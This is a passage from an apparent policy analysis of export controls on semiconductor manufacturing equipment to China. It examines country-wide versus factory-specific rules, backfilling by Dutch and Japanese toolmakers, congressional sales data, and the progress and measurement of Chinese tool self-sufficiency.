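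A company-wide rule would cover Hua Hong's Fab 8a without anyone having to find out what the building was for. But the group runs seven fabs, and Reuters linked only Fab 6 to 7 nm work. Fab 5 makes chips at 40 to 55 nm. Li (2026), in *China specialty foundry Hua Hong Grace rides 40nm low-power process*, reported that the group's 40 nm ultra-low-power process had reached stable mass production and that its Wuxi line was still adding capacity. A company-wide rule would also cut those lines off from American tools, even though they are far from the thresholds.

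Company-wide rules can also push work towards companies that officials have not listed. Sources told Reuters in April 2026 that Huawei planned to move part of its AI chip production from SMIC, which is on the Entity List, to Hua Hong. Huawei may have wanted more capacity than SMIC could offer, but either way, the move would put an advanced line at a company that the list does not cover.

Under a country-wide rule, officials need to identify only the tool, not the factory using it. BIS says that controls calibrated to spare ordinary production tend to be more complex than broad ones. But a country-wide rule would also hurt those who make or buy older chips. According to the Hindustan Times, China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and could not expand that production without new DUV scanners. The supply of older memory chips would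 tighten too. Officials would also have to decide whether to exempt Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, so they would still have to do some of the work of judging individual factories.

The size of these errors depends on the tool. If only advanced lines use a machine, a country-wide ban does little harm to ordinary fabs, and officials don't have to decide which factories are advanced. The equipment rule works roughly this way, though some of the tools it covers also have uses in older fabs. Implanters and general-purpose etchers are harder to control because every 28 nm line needs them. A country-wide ban on these machines stops more advanced production than a factory list does, but it also does more damage to ordinary chipmaking. A factory list relies on officials finding out about places like Fab 8a before the tools arrive.

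## Replacing American tools with Dutch, Japanese and other foreign ones

Even if officials identify a 7 nm fab in time and stop American companies from supplying it from any country, the fab can order from Dutch or Japanese toolmakers instead. Selling what a restricted supplier is no longer allowed to sell is called backfilling. How far it undoes an American control depends on what Dutch and Japanese rules allow and whether the foreign machine can do the same job.

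### Where the three governments' controls differ

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan each require licences for a list of sensitive tools going to any buyer in China. McGuire considers the lists largely aligned, apart from some immersion scanners that the allies still let their companies sell. The three countries differ more over sales of other tools to fabs that make advanced chips.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
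|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | October 2022 | September 2023; no EUV scanners for China since 2019 | July 2023 |
| Tools controlled for the whole of China | More than three dozen types needed only for advanced chips | EUV scanners, the most capable immersion scanners and other listed tools | 23 types at the start, for lithography, etching, deposition, annealing, cleaning and inspection |
| Other tools for named advanced fabs | Licence for every tool subject to the EAR, however ordinary | Licence for certain tools only, such as older immersion scanners | Licence for certain tools only |

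An American company needs a licence to sell SMIC South any etching tool, even one designed for much older chips, and BIS will normally refuse. A Japanese company may ship the fab a similar machine from Japan unless that type is on Japan's own lists, because the United States exempts tools shipped from there. Many of the machines on a 7 nm line are "node-agnostic", meaning that fabs use them for old and new chips alike. The American, Dutch and Japanese governments have left most of these tools off their country-wide lists to spare ordinary chipmaking, but only the United States bars all of them from the advanced fabs.

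The Dutch government has widened its controls in steps. The original order, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023), took effect on 1 September 2023. It allows the government to attach conditions to a licence, and to withdraw one for reasons of foreign or security policy. Under an amendment, the Netherlands took over licensing of older immersion scanners on 7 September 2024 (Staatscourant, 2024). Another, published in January 2025, extended the licence requirement to more equipment from 1 April 2025 (Staatscourant, 2025). Licences that companies already held kept their old terms under both amendments, so the new restrictions did not necessarily stop shipments straight away. In November 2025 the government replaced the annex that lists the controlled tools and repealed a separate order on dual-use goods (Staatscourant, 2025).

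A Dutch licence requirement also leaves room for approval. *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (Government of the Netherlands, 2024) says that officials assess each application individually and that the measure is "not an export ban". It covers exports from the Netherlands to destinations outside the EU, so on its face it doesn't cover a deposition tool that the Dutch company ASM builds in Singapore. Under the American terms of December 2024, ASM would need a US licence to ship such a tool to a Footnote 5 fab only if the tool were one of the more sensitive types.

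The Netherlands is unlikely to match American export controls voluntarily soon. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reported in November that the government prefers case-by-case licensing to blanket restrictions. A week later the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that his country "will not be dictated to", according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026). Japanese industry has sounded more accommodating. Mark Dougherty, head of Tokyo Electron's American unit, welcomed more coordination between Washington and Tokyo in Reuters' *China Evaded Restrictions to Buy $38 Billion in Advanced Chipmaking Gear* (2025).

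### Which American machines have foreign substitutes

A legal gap matters only where a foreign company makes a usable substitute. The table lists the main alternatives for each step. The last column is a judgement based on the companies' product ranges and market positions, because toolmakers do not publish comparisons of rival machines on the same production line.

| Step | Main American suppliers | Foreign alternatives | How well they can replace the American tools |
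|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | Lam Research, Applied Materials | Tokyo Electron, Hitachi High-Tech | Well at 28 nm and for many steps at 7 nm; less well for the most demanding steps, where fabs have built their process around Lam |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research | Tokyo Electron, ASM, Kokusai Electric | Well for many films at both nodes; less well for sputtered metal films, a speciality of Applied Materials |
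| Ion implantation | Applied Materials, Axcelis | Sumitomo Heavy Industries, Nissin Ion Equipment | Usable at 28 nm; less certain at 7 nm, and in limited supply |
| Coating and developing | None of importance | Tokyo Electron, Screen | No replacement needed |
| Cleaning | Lam Research | Screen, Tokyo Electron | Well at both nodes |
| Measurement and inspection | KLA, Applied Materials | Hitachi High-Tech, ASML | Only in part; worst for optical inspection, which finds defects |

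Applied Materials, which sells tools for most other chipmaking steps, does not make coating and developing machines. Japan therefore has more power than the United States over this step, and a Japanese ban would hurt fabs that an American ban would not affect.

Few foreign companies make ion implanters. Two American companies, Applied Materials and Axcelis, held about 84 per cent of the market in 2024. If Chinese fabs moved all their orders to Japanese suppliers at once, those suppliers would have to expand a lot, and a shortage of machines could delay a fab even if the Japanese ones worked just as well as the American ones.

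Measurement and inspection tools are the hardest American tools to replace with foreign ones. McGuire overstated this in telling Congress that the five largest toolmakers make all of them, which leaves out Hitachi High-Tech, whose electron microscopes measure the width of features in many fabs. But those microscopes are too slow to search whole wafers for defects, as KLA's optical machines do. A fab without KLA's machines would find faults later, after spending more on the wafer.

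Etching and deposition matter more in China than elsewhere because Chinese fabs depend on multi-patterning. ASML told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that its immersion scanners could help make 3 to 5 nm chips only alongside advanced deposition and etching equipment, and even then the yield would probably be too low to make economic sense. Tokyo Electron sells both kinds of equipment, so an American ban on etchers and deposition tools would do much less damage if Japan did not join it.

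### The cost of changing supplier

Engineers write a recipe for each step on each type of machine, setting the gases, pressure, power, temperature and timing. A recipe for a Lam etcher will not work unchanged on a Tokyo Electron etcher because their chambers spread the plasma differently. To qualify the new machine, the fab runs test wafers, measures the results and adjusts the recipe. It then makes complete chips and compares their electrical behaviour and yield with those of chips made using the old machine. The steps before and after may need changes too, since an etch recipe depends on the film that the deposition tool laid down. A contract chipmaker may also need its customers' approval for the change.

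Lost yield can cost more than the engineers' time. The line in the earlier example makes 3,000 wafers a month, with 60 large chips on each, so every percentage point of yield is worth 1,800 working chips a month. If a new etcher lowered the yield from 40 to 30 per cent while engineers tuned it, the line would lose 18,000 working chips a month, a quarter of its output.

American tools already on a fab's line can keep running as long as the fab can maintain them, so it needs substitutes mainly when it expands. A new fab can develop its process on Japanese machines from the start and has no old recipes to replace. Adding capacity to an existing line is harder, because the new machines have to match the old ones.

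Some Chinese fabs began switching away from American tools before they had to. Yangtze Memory (YMTC) began a campaign to remove American technology in 2019, three years before it joined the Entity List. According to a Nikkei Asia report cited by CSIS, more than 800 staff at YMTC and its suppliers worked on the campaign full-time. Industry sources also told CSIS that Chinese customers were requiring toolmakers to keep American citizens out of their supply chains. A fab that has made these changes can replace American tools faster when new controls take effect, and American companies may lose its business even without new controls.

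### The Select Committee's investigation

The most detailed public figures on allied sales come from *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP. Over 11 months, the committee collected sales data from Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron for their fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. It assumed the data were accurate and let the companies comment on its findings. It has not published the data, so outsiders can only check whether the results are consistent with each other and with the companies' accounts.

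The five companies earned $38 billion from China in 2024, which was 39 per cent of their worldwide revenue and 66 per cent more than they earned there in 2022. The figure includes services as well as machines, equipment for old types of chip, and sales to all chip facilities in China, including those with foreign owners. The Reuters headline is therefore misleading when it describes the purchases as advanced gear that China bought by evading restrictions.

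The committee objects that the law allowed the sales. It did not look for illegal sales and does not accuse any of the companies of breaking American, Dutch or Japanese law. The Reuters article also says that Chinese firms bought the equipment legally.

The committee also uses the term "restricted entity" broadly, to cover companies on any of three American lists and their known affiliates. The Entity List restricts exports. The other two, a Treasury list that restricts investment and a Defense Department list of companies with military ties, do not impose an export licence requirement. CXMT, for example, counts as restricted although it is not on the Entity List. Some sales that the committee counts as going to restricted companies therefore needed no licence, even when an American company made them.

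The committee gives several examples of foreign firms selling where American ones were largely shut out:

- **Pengxinwei (PXW)**, a logic fab linked to Huawei, joined the Entity List in December 2022. It was among the thirty largest Chinese customers of both Tokyo Electron and ASML between 2022 and 2024, but not of any American toolmaker.
- **SwaySure, Pengxinxu (PST) and SiEn** are three of the five Chinese fabs already mentioned as customers of every major toolmaker. When the United States listed them in December 2024, Dutch and Japanese companies had no general legal duty to stop selling to them.
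- **SMIC's Beijing business** is another of those five fabs, although it had been on the Entity List since 2020. McGuire says that SMIC South, which has lost access to American technology, still receives allied tools.

In 2024, Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion of equipment to companies that were already restricted, and ASML sold $2.98 billion. The three American companies together sold $786 million. BIS still allowed some American sales by granting licences. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024, and BIS approved 110 and denied 22. Another applied for 66 and received 39. The committee thinks the approved licences were very unlikely to be for advanced equipment.

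### How much of the growth was backfilling

The committee says non-American companies increased their sales to restricted entities as the United States tightened its controls. The table compares those sales in 2022 and 2024, counting only customers that were restricted at the time of sale. The 2022 figures are calculated from the growth rates the committee reports.

| | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
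| ASML and Tokyo Electron | Less than $1.4 billion | $4.2 billion | Up more than $2.8 billion |
| Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA | About $1.8 billion | $0.8 billion | Down about $1 billion |

The foreign companies appear to have gained nearly three times what the American ones lost, but ASML and Tokyo Electron were also selling much more to China as a whole. Their sales to restricted companies more than tripled, while the share of their China revenue that came from those companies rose by about half. If both figures are right, their total China revenue at least roughly doubled. McGuire mistook the rise in share for growth in total China revenue when he told Congress that this revenue had grown by only 50 per cent. His error makes the shift towards restricted customers look bigger than it was.

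If the restricted companies' share had stayed at its 2022 level, ASML and Tokyo Electron would have sold them about $2.8 billion in 2024 instead of $4.2 billion. The rise in the share therefore accounts for about $1.4 billion, which is a generous estimate of backfilling. ASML made most of the $4.2 billion in sales, and its main products are lithography machines, which none of the three American companies sells. The share also rises whenever the United States lists an existing customer, as it did with YMTC and PXW in December 2022, even if that customer buys no more than before.

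Tokyo Electron is the better test because it competes directly with Lam and Applied Materials. If its share of the $1.4 billion matched its share of total sales to restricted companies, backfilling was worth about $0.4 billion, or less than half of what the American companies lost. This rough estimate leaves out Screen, ASM, Hitachi High-Tech and other suppliers that the committee did not investigate. Tokyo Electron's annual figures also suggest that backfilling was limited. Between 2023 and 2024 its sales to restricted companies rose in dollars but fell from 24.6 to 21.3 per cent of its China revenue, because the rest of its China business grew faster.

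The American figures are less reliable. Applied Materials supplied its figures on a different basis, counting sales to companies that were restricted in November 2024, not at the time of each sale. The main text of the committee's report also gives a 56 per cent fall in American sales to companies restricted at the time of sale, but an endnote gives a 16 per cent rise. The fall fits the committee's other figures better, including those for Lam.

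### When the customer changes instead of the supplier

Lam's sales to restricted companies fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024. Over the same period, its sales to all the companies restricted by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. Many of these companies were not yet listed when they bought the tools. The committee suspects that Lam moved its sales from listed fabs to new ones that were taking over their work. The United States listed several of the new fabs in December 2024.

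The figures fit this explanation, but they don't prove that Lam planned it. A new fab buying its first machines will spend heavily whoever owns it, and Lam may simply have been filling its orders. Lam's motive makes little difference to the effect on China's chipmaking, because the work could continue at a new fab with American tools, without a Japanese replacement.

This was also true of other toolmakers. Companies that were restricted by February 2025 provided 20 per cent of worldwide revenue in 2024 for two of the American toolmakers, and 19 per cent for ASML and Tokyo Electron. But sales to companies that were already restricted when they bought the tools made up 2 per cent of revenue for the Americans and 9 per cent for the foreign companies. American and allied firms thus depended about equally on the same Chinese customers. The main difference was that the American companies made most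 of their sales before the United States listed the buyers.

Aligning Dutch and Japanese controls with the Entity List would therefore close only part of the gap. If the allies had barred every sale to restricted companies in 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron would have lost $4.2 billion, but all five companies could have kept supplying fabs that the United States had not yet listed.

### Stockpiling and the wider market

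Total sales are a poor measure of backfilling, because they also depend on how much equipment China buys and on demand in other countries. The committee's figures imply that the five companies' revenue from China rose from about $23 billion in 2022 to $38 billion in 2024, while their revenue from everywhere else fell from about $69 billion to $59 billion. Part of the growth in China came from old orders. Some toolmakers told the committee that they shipped Chinese orders from 2021 and 2022 because customers elsewhere had cut their spending in 2023.

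Stockpiling added to the growth. According to CSIS, the heads of ASML and ASM told investors in July 2024 that Chinese purchases would probably fall while customers put to use what they had already bought. *Slaying Self-Reliance* (2024), by the New York research firm Rhodium Group, found signs of stockpiling in Chinese customs data. The average price of imported lithography systems rose by more than 200 per cent between early 2022 and early 2024, while that of ASML's non-EUV systems worldwide rose by about 20 per cent. Rhodium concludes that Chinese buyers had mostly switched to more advanced machines.

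American companies' China revenue rose by roughly $6 billion between 2022 and 2024, but their share of the five companies' sales there fell from about 62 to 54 per cent. Growth in ASML's sales probably explains most of that fall. McGuire says that China bought 90 of its immersion scanners in 2024, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. The overall fall in American market share is therefore not evidence that Japanese etchers have replaced American ones.

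The period after the December 2024 rule is a better test of backfilling, because the United States listed more fabs just as the boom was fading. If backfilling had been the main effect, Tokyo Electron and ASML should have sold more to restricted companies. Their sales to these companies seem to have fallen below the 2024 level in the first months of 2025, though they stayed above the 2022 level. Dougherty told Reuters that the whole industry's sales to China had begun to decline that year, partly because of new rules. The committee warns that a few months of data cannot show whether the fall will last.

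Later results are mixed. Applied Materials' China revenue fell in fiscal 2025 and China's share of Lam's sales shrank in 2026, but ASML earned about €10.8 billion from China in 2025, slightly more than in 2024 and 33 per cent of its €32.7 billion revenue, according to IO+. ASML's figures mostly reflect demand for lithography machines and are little evidence of whether fabs are replacing American tools. The most useful evidence would be sales by Tokyo Electron, Screen and ASM to particular Chinese fabs, but like other toolmakers, they publish revenue by country and not by customer.

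### South Korea and other suppliers

South Korean tools can replace some American ones. Wonik IPS and Jusung Engineering make deposition tools, and Samsung's subsidiary Semes makes cleaning tools. Hanmi Semiconductor makes machines that bond DRAM chips into stacks of high-bandwidth memory. These companies each offer a narrower range than Tokyo Electron, and they are more useful to memory makers such as CXMT than to a logic fab that needs a full set of tools.

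Rhodium Group points out that South Korea is outside the 33 exempt countries, so its toolmakers need American licences for the more sensitive tools unless Seoul adopts equivalent controls. The United States has some leverage over South Korea because Samsung and SK Hynix depend on annual American licences to run their fabs in China.

Rhodium says that American licensing applies to toolmakers headquartered in Taiwan, Israel or Malaysia whatever their governments do, unless the United States changes the terms. This matters most in Israel, where Nova makes measurement tools that could fill part of the gap left by KLA. German companies were exempt from the new rules when Rhodium was writing in December 2024, even though their government had resisted matching the American controls. The United States could remove that exemption, as it could for Japan and the Netherlands.

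## Replacing foreign tools with Chinese ones, step by step through the process

If the Netherlands and Japan also refuse to supply a fab, it can still buy Chinese tools. Chinese companies now make machines for every step of chipmaking, though quality varies widely by step. McGuire says that a fab with only Chinese tools probably couldn't make chips finer than 90 nm. Lithography is probably the reason, because Chinese machines for some other steps are already used on production lines for much finer chips. China's leading fabs own foreign lithography scanners, so Chinese suppliers only have to provide tools for the other steps.

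### From a product launch to a production line

Reports of Chinese progress often fail to distinguish four stages that can be years apart. First, a toolmaker announces a machine by showing it at a trade fair or claiming that it suits a certain node. Next, a fab tries the machine on test wafers. If the resulting chips work well enough, the fab then qualifies it for one manufacturing step. Finally, the fab begins volume production, running ordinary wafers through the machine every day, and the best sign of success is a repeat order.

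Different outlets have placed a 5 nm etcher from the Shanghai toolmaker AMEC (Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment) at three of these stages. According to TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026), the machine had entered validation, or trials, at TSMC. According to CNews' *Китай резко ускорил импортозамещение «железа» для выпуска чипов* (2026), which drew on TrendForce, it had reportedly passed TSMC's tests. According to Soha's *Mỹ càng làm khó, quốc gia này lại càng mạnh*, which drew on Nikkei, it is reportedly already making 5 nm chips. The outlets may mean different versions of the machine. TSMC is Taiwanese, so a successful trial there would not show that a Chinese fab was making 5 nm chips with it.

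### Where Chinese tools stand at each step

The table leaves out scanners. Fabs rarely disclose which steps a machine performs, so the fourth column gives the most advanced use supported by some public evidence. Other steps of the same kind on the same line may still need foreign machines.

| Step | Main Chinese makers | Chinese share in China | Most advanced use | Still mostly foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
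| Etching | AMEC, Naura | Over 40 per cent (2025) | 14 nm logic and memory with over 300 layers; on trial at 7 nm | The narrowest and deepest etches |
| Deposition | Naura, Piotech, AMEC | Over 40 per cent (2025) | YMTC's NAND lines | The most precise atomic-layer films |
| Stripping and cleaning | Naura, ACM Research | About 50 per cent (2025) | Orders for 28 nm lines | Cleaning of the most fragile structures |
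| Polishing | Hwatsing | 26 per cent (2020), higher since | Machines suited to 14 nm; volume use there unconfirmed | Polishing for the finest chips |
| Coating and developing | Kingsemi | Low | Machines offered for 28 nm | Machines that work alongside immersion scanners |
| Implantation | Wanye, Naura | Low | No firm evidence below 28 nm | Most implanters for advanced lines |
| Measurement and inspection | Skyverse, Jingce | 25 per cent at most | No firm evidence below 28 nm | High-end inspection |

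Among these steps, Chinese toolmakers are strongest in etching for advanced chips. The 40 per cent figure comes from the China Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's trade body. TrendForce estimated the share at about 24 per cent in 2020. Naura, a state-backed company and China's largest toolmaker, has made the clearest recent advance. Two sources told Reuters that Naura was testing its etchers on a 7 nm line at SMIC, after putting them to work at 14 nm (*China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers*, 2025). Naura also supplies etchers for memory chips with more than 300 layers, although Reuters does not say for which steps. The hardest step is etching holes about 100 nanometres wide and several thousand nanometres deep through the whole stack, without letting them bend or narrow.

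YMTC raised the Chinese share of one common type of deposition tool, which uses a plasma to help form the film, from 15 to 30 per cent by buying more machines from Piotech. Foreign companies still supplied the other 70 per cent, although YMTC had begun removing American technology in 2019.

CSET found that Chinese companies' share of the deposition market, apparently worldwide, rose from 2 to 7 per cent over five years. China buys about two-fifths of the world's wafer-processing equipment, so if Chinese toolmakers received 40 per cent of the money spent on deposition tools there, they would have about 16 per cent of the world market. Unless their share has jumped since CSET's five years ended, the trade association's 40 per cent figure is probably based on the number of machines, so a cheap tool counts as much as an expensive one.

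Stripping, which removes used resin from the wafer, is easier than most steps because the machine has to remove all the resin without forming a pattern. CSET found that Chinese companies had caught up with Japanese ones in dry stripping tools. Analysts cited by Reuters put China at roughly 50 per cent self-sufficiency in stripping and cleaning, which Japanese companies used to dominate. ACM Research won a large order for cleaning tools for Hua Hong's 28 nm lines. According to *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase*, by the market-research firm Yole Group, wet cleaning has a high Chinese share, but etching, deposition and polishing are now moving faster.

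According to TrendForce, the three weakest steps are coating, implantation and measurement, and Wanye's implanter business is at an early stage. Coating machines feed wafers straight into the scanner, the most expensive machine in a fab, so the scanner stands idle if the coating machine stops. A shortage of implanters delayed SMIC's Beijing expansion in 2021, and Naura announced its first implanter only in 2025.

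The 25 per cent share for measurement tools is doubtful. CNews took it from the Taiwanese site Anue, which also puts the Chinese share of lithography tools at 18 per cent. CSET found Chinese lithography suppliers only in scanners for old types of chip, where they had a 4 per cent share. Anue's figures therefore probably include many simple machines. Yole Group says high-end measurement and inspection still depend on foreign suppliers.

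SiCarrier, the Huawei-backed company that helped with Huali's 7 nm research, makes tools for several of these steps. It has shown a wide range of machines since 2025, but their only publicly known uses are in testing and research. Huawei can test tools in its own network of fabs without announcing it, so SiCarrier may be further ahead than is publicly known.

### Why a matching specification is not enough

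A toolmaker's brochure may list the narrowest line an etcher can cut and its speed, usually measured on test wafers. A fab also needs the etch to be as deep at the edge of the wafer as in the middle, and to stay consistent from month to month. Every chamber of every machine must perform alike, so that a wafer can go to whichever is free.

Small differences between tools add up because a wafer passes through the same kind of tool many times. If a 7 nm chip goes through 60 etch steps and a new etcher ruins an extra 0.5 per cent of chips at each one, only 74 per cent of the chips that would have worked still do. A production line's yield would then fall from 40 per cent to about 30 per cent. A 0.5 per cent loss would be hard to spot in a test of a single step.

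A fab also needs more machines if their uptime, the share of the time that they are fit to run, is lower. A fab that needs 20 foreign etchers at 90 per cent uptime would need 23 Chinese ones at 80 per cent. *China Semicap*, a Bernstein report by Lin, Rasgon and colleagues (2026), says that Chinese toolmakers can charge about 20 per cent less where their machines perform about as well. At that discount, the 23 Chinese etchers would cost 8 per cent less than the 20 foreign ones, before the cost of extra floor space and staff. The report says that Chinese tools still trail in yield and uptime, though the gap is closing very fast for some types.

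A fab also has to requalify its process for each new machine, as it does when it switches from American to Japanese tools. Chinese toolmakers take almost a year to turn an order into revenue, probably because Chinese fabs test a machine for months before accepting it. Foreign companies take one or two quarters, since they count a sale once the machine ships. Changing many tools at once is harder, because if the yield falls, engineers cannot easily tell which machine caused it.

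Chinese toolmakers are trying to make their products more consistent. On 24 November 2026 the industry released its first quality management standard for chip equipment and components, developed under Naura's lead. According to Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Chipmaking Equipment Quality Standard to Boost Industry Competitiveness*, toolmakers had previously relied on general manufacturing standards.

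Samsung and SK Hynix can order from almost any toolmaker, yet both have used Chinese machines. This is some of the best evidence of the tools' quality, and it suggests that some are good enough for two of the world's leading memory makers. *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly seek China-free chip tool buffer against US controls* (Chen, 2026) says the two companies are now reportedly replacing some of these machines with tools from South Korea, the United States and elsewhere. The stated reason is fear of tighter American controls, not poor performance. It is not clear which steps the machines perform or which plants they are in, and a cleaning tool on an older line would be little evidence of how well Chinese tools etch at 7 nm.

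### Why published self-sufficiency rates differ

Analysts' estimates of the share of chip tools that China makes for itself vary widely, even for the same year. The main ones, in per cent, are these:

| Estimate by | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | 8 | 14 | 16 | 21 | 26 | Chinese toolmakers' share of spending on wafer-processing tools in China |
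| Yole Group | 8 | | | 23.2 | | Not stated, but close to Bernstein's figures |
| CSIS | | 9.6 | | | | Share of the money spent by customers in China |
| McGuire | | 14 | | | | Share of the Chinese market |
| China Semiconductor Industry Association | | | 25 | 35 | | Share of tools installed or in use |

McGuire's 14 per cent for 2023 matches Bernstein's figure. According to Soha, Tetsuo Omori of Techno Systems Research in Japan estimates 20 to 30 per cent, up from about 10 per cent three years earlier. These analysts broadly agree about the size and speed of the rise. The trade association's 35 per cent is the outlier, and *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) describes it as a share of installed tools, not of spending.

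The choice between counting machines and counting money could account for the whole gap. Take an invented line with 100 tools:

- 5 foreign scanners at $50 million each, or $250 million
- 60 other foreign tools at $5 million each, or $300 million
- 35 Chinese tools at $4 million each, or $140 million

Chinese tools make up 35 per cent of the line by number but only 20 per cent by value, or 32 per cent without the scanners. A published share therefore means little unless its publisher says whether it is by number or by value, and whether it includes lithography.

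The Chinese share also depends on when sales are counted. Bernstein expects Chinese toolmakers to earn $15 billion in 2026, mostly from orders that fabs placed in 2025. Counting that money in 2025, alongside the $39 billion of tools that China imported, would have raised the Chinese share for that year from 21 per cent to about 28. Stockpiling also affects the share, because a foreign machine in a warehouse counts as spending but not as an installed tool.

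Chinese tools make up a larger share of new production lines than of all fabs. If a fab with 100 tools, 20 of them Chinese, added 20 more tools and bought half of those from Chinese companies, its share of Chinese tools would rise only from 20 to 25 per cent. A news report that half the tools in a new line are Chinese can therefore be true while most of the country's production still depends on foreign machines.

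Chinese toolmakers can gain market share even while Chinese fabs spend more on foreign tools. Bernstein forecasts that Chinese toolmakers' sales will triple to $33 billion by 2028, bringing their share of the Chinese market to 43 per cent. It also expects foreign companies' sales to China to rise from $39 billion in 2025 to about $44 billion in 2027 and stay there in 2028. Someone judging an export control should look at which foreign machines still reach advanced production lines, since the national share can rise while the supply of those machines stays the same.

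### The requirement to buy half from Chinese companies

Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters in December 2025 that chipmakers seeking state approval to build or expand a plant must show, through their procurement tenders, that at least half of the equipment will be Chinese. The government has not published this requirement, and the industry ministry did not respond to Reuters. *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (Van Gerven, 2026) also describes the requirement as a condition for approving expansions.

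Officials usually reject applications that fall short, but allow some flexibility when suppliers cannot deliver. They relax the requirement for advanced lines because Chinese companies do not yet make everything those lines need. The requirement is therefore strictest for older chips, for which fabs can still buy foreign tools, and least strict for the 7 nm lines that worry American officials. One Reuters source said the authorities would prefer plants to use much more than half Chinese equipment, and eventually want them to use nothing else.

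It is unclear whether officials measure the Chinese share by number of tools or by spending. On the invented line above, scanners take 36 per cent of the spending. The fab would have to spend 78 per cent of the rest of its budget on Chinese tools to reach half by value, but would need to buy only 50 of the 95 other tools from Chinese companies to reach half by number. Officials who want applications to succeed can choose whichever measure is easier to meet.

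Earlier reports of such a target varied. In August 2024, Pan's *China advances in chip tool self-sufficiency but lithography still a 'choke point'* described an unwritten rule that local tools should make up at least 70 per cent of a production line. That was far above what Chinese toolmakers were selling at the time, so fabs either did not follow the rule or applied it only to some lines. TrendForce reports that Beijing is aiming for 70 per cent for older types of chip by 2027.

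Subsidies also encourage chipmakers to buy Chinese tools. The chipmaker Nexchip has said it can receive them if more than half of the equipment is local on its lines at 120 nm or older, or 25 per cent on its lines at 40 and 28 nm. Bernstein's analysts think officials set these thresholds slightly above the existing shares of local equipment. The industry ministry also pays wafer fabs up to 15 per cent of the cost of Chinese tools, according to VietNamNet's *Trung Quốc vượt mục tiêu tự chủ thiết bị bán dẫn*.

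YMTC plans to exceed the requirement by buying as much as 70 per cent of the tools for its fourth NAND fab from Chinese companies, a much larger share than at its existing fabs (Wang, 2026, *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab*). NAND suits this plan because it takes more etching and deposition and less lithography than a logic chip. The 70 per cent share is still a target, and *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026) notes that advanced NAND still depends on foreign equipment.

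### Do export controls speed up Chinese toolmaking?

Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, warned in early 2023 that China would develop its own machines if it could not buy them. Opponents of the MATCH Act now say the same about that bill. Many people in the Chinese industry, including the insiders quoted in Yicai Global's *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say*, agree that controls have already pushed China to develop its own machines.

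According to Bernstein's analysts, leading fabs kept Chinese toolmakers as backups before October 2022 because buying the best foreign machines was the fastest way to improve a process. Once fabs could no longer count on those machines, the analysts say, helping local suppliers was in their own interest. They let Chinese companies test early versions of their tools on production lines, told them what went wrong, and spent more on checking and improving the tools. A former Naura employee similarly told Reuters that SMIC had not really given Chinese firms a chance until American restrictions left it no choice.

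The pattern across chip types supports this explanation. Before 2025, most of the rise in the Chinese share came from advanced logic and NAND, where the need was most urgent. Older logic chips began to catch up only in 2026, and Bernstein expects DRAM to follow in 2027 as CXMT moves away from American suppliers. This is good evidence because the fabs are all in China and buy from the same toolmakers, but differ in how hard it is for them to get foreign machines.

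According to ECNS's *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency* (2026), the Japanese research firm Global Net ranked three Chinese companies among the world's twenty largest toolmakers in 2025, up from one in 2022. Naura rose from eighth to fifth. The ranking relies partly on estimates. Naura also filed 779 patents in 2025, more than double its total in either 2020 or 2021.

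CSIS replies that Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency in chip technology began long before the controls, with a 2006 science plan that called for it. In 2015 the government set a target for Chinese companies to supply 30 per cent of the equipment for 20 to 14 nm chips before 2025. It also set a 2030 deadline for a Chinese EUV scanner. Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the broad controls.

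CSIS also found that China made its greatest progress in industries that faced no controls. China dominates the production of solar cells and the machines that make them, which the United States never restricted. Naura makes equipment for both solar cells and chips, and it is much further behind in chips. CSIS attributes the difference mainly to the greater complexity of chip tools. The comparison is therefore good evidence that an industry can catch up without controls, but weak evidence about whether controls speed up progress in an industry as difficult as chip equipment.

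Bernstein's figures imply that Chinese toolmakers' sales grew by roughly three-quarters in 2022, 60 per cent in 2023, 40 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025. These companies book a sale almost a year after the order, so most of the 2022 revenue came from orders that fabs placed before the October controls. Growth was therefore fastest before the controls could have affected it. Small companies find it easier to grow quickly, so the later slowdown does not show that the controls had no effect, but they do not seem to have started the boom.

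Research spending by the largest listed Chinese toolmakers follows a similar path in CSIS's data, growing very fast before 2021 and somewhat more slowly afterwards. The data leave out Huawei's toolmakers, which may be among the biggest spenders. CSIS suggests that early American actions against companies such as ZTE, a telecoms firm, made China keener to replace foreign tools without making foreign help harder to get. The 2022 and 2023 controls added little to that motivation but cut off much of the help, including American engineers and parts. CSIS calls this explanation plausible but unproven. It adds that stockpiling of foreign machines may have temporarily reduced orders for Chinese ones.

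The evidence suggests that export controls gave advanced fabs a reason to work with local toolmakers that subsidies alone had not, which probably brought some etching and deposition tools into use sooner. China was already pursuing self-sufficiency before the controls and would probably continue if they were lifted. The requirement that half of fabs' equipment be Chinese now guarantees orders for local toolmakers even where foreign machines are freely available, so a further control would add little to demand for Chinese tools on older lines. It would matter more for DRAM, where fabs have been slower to buy Chinese tools.

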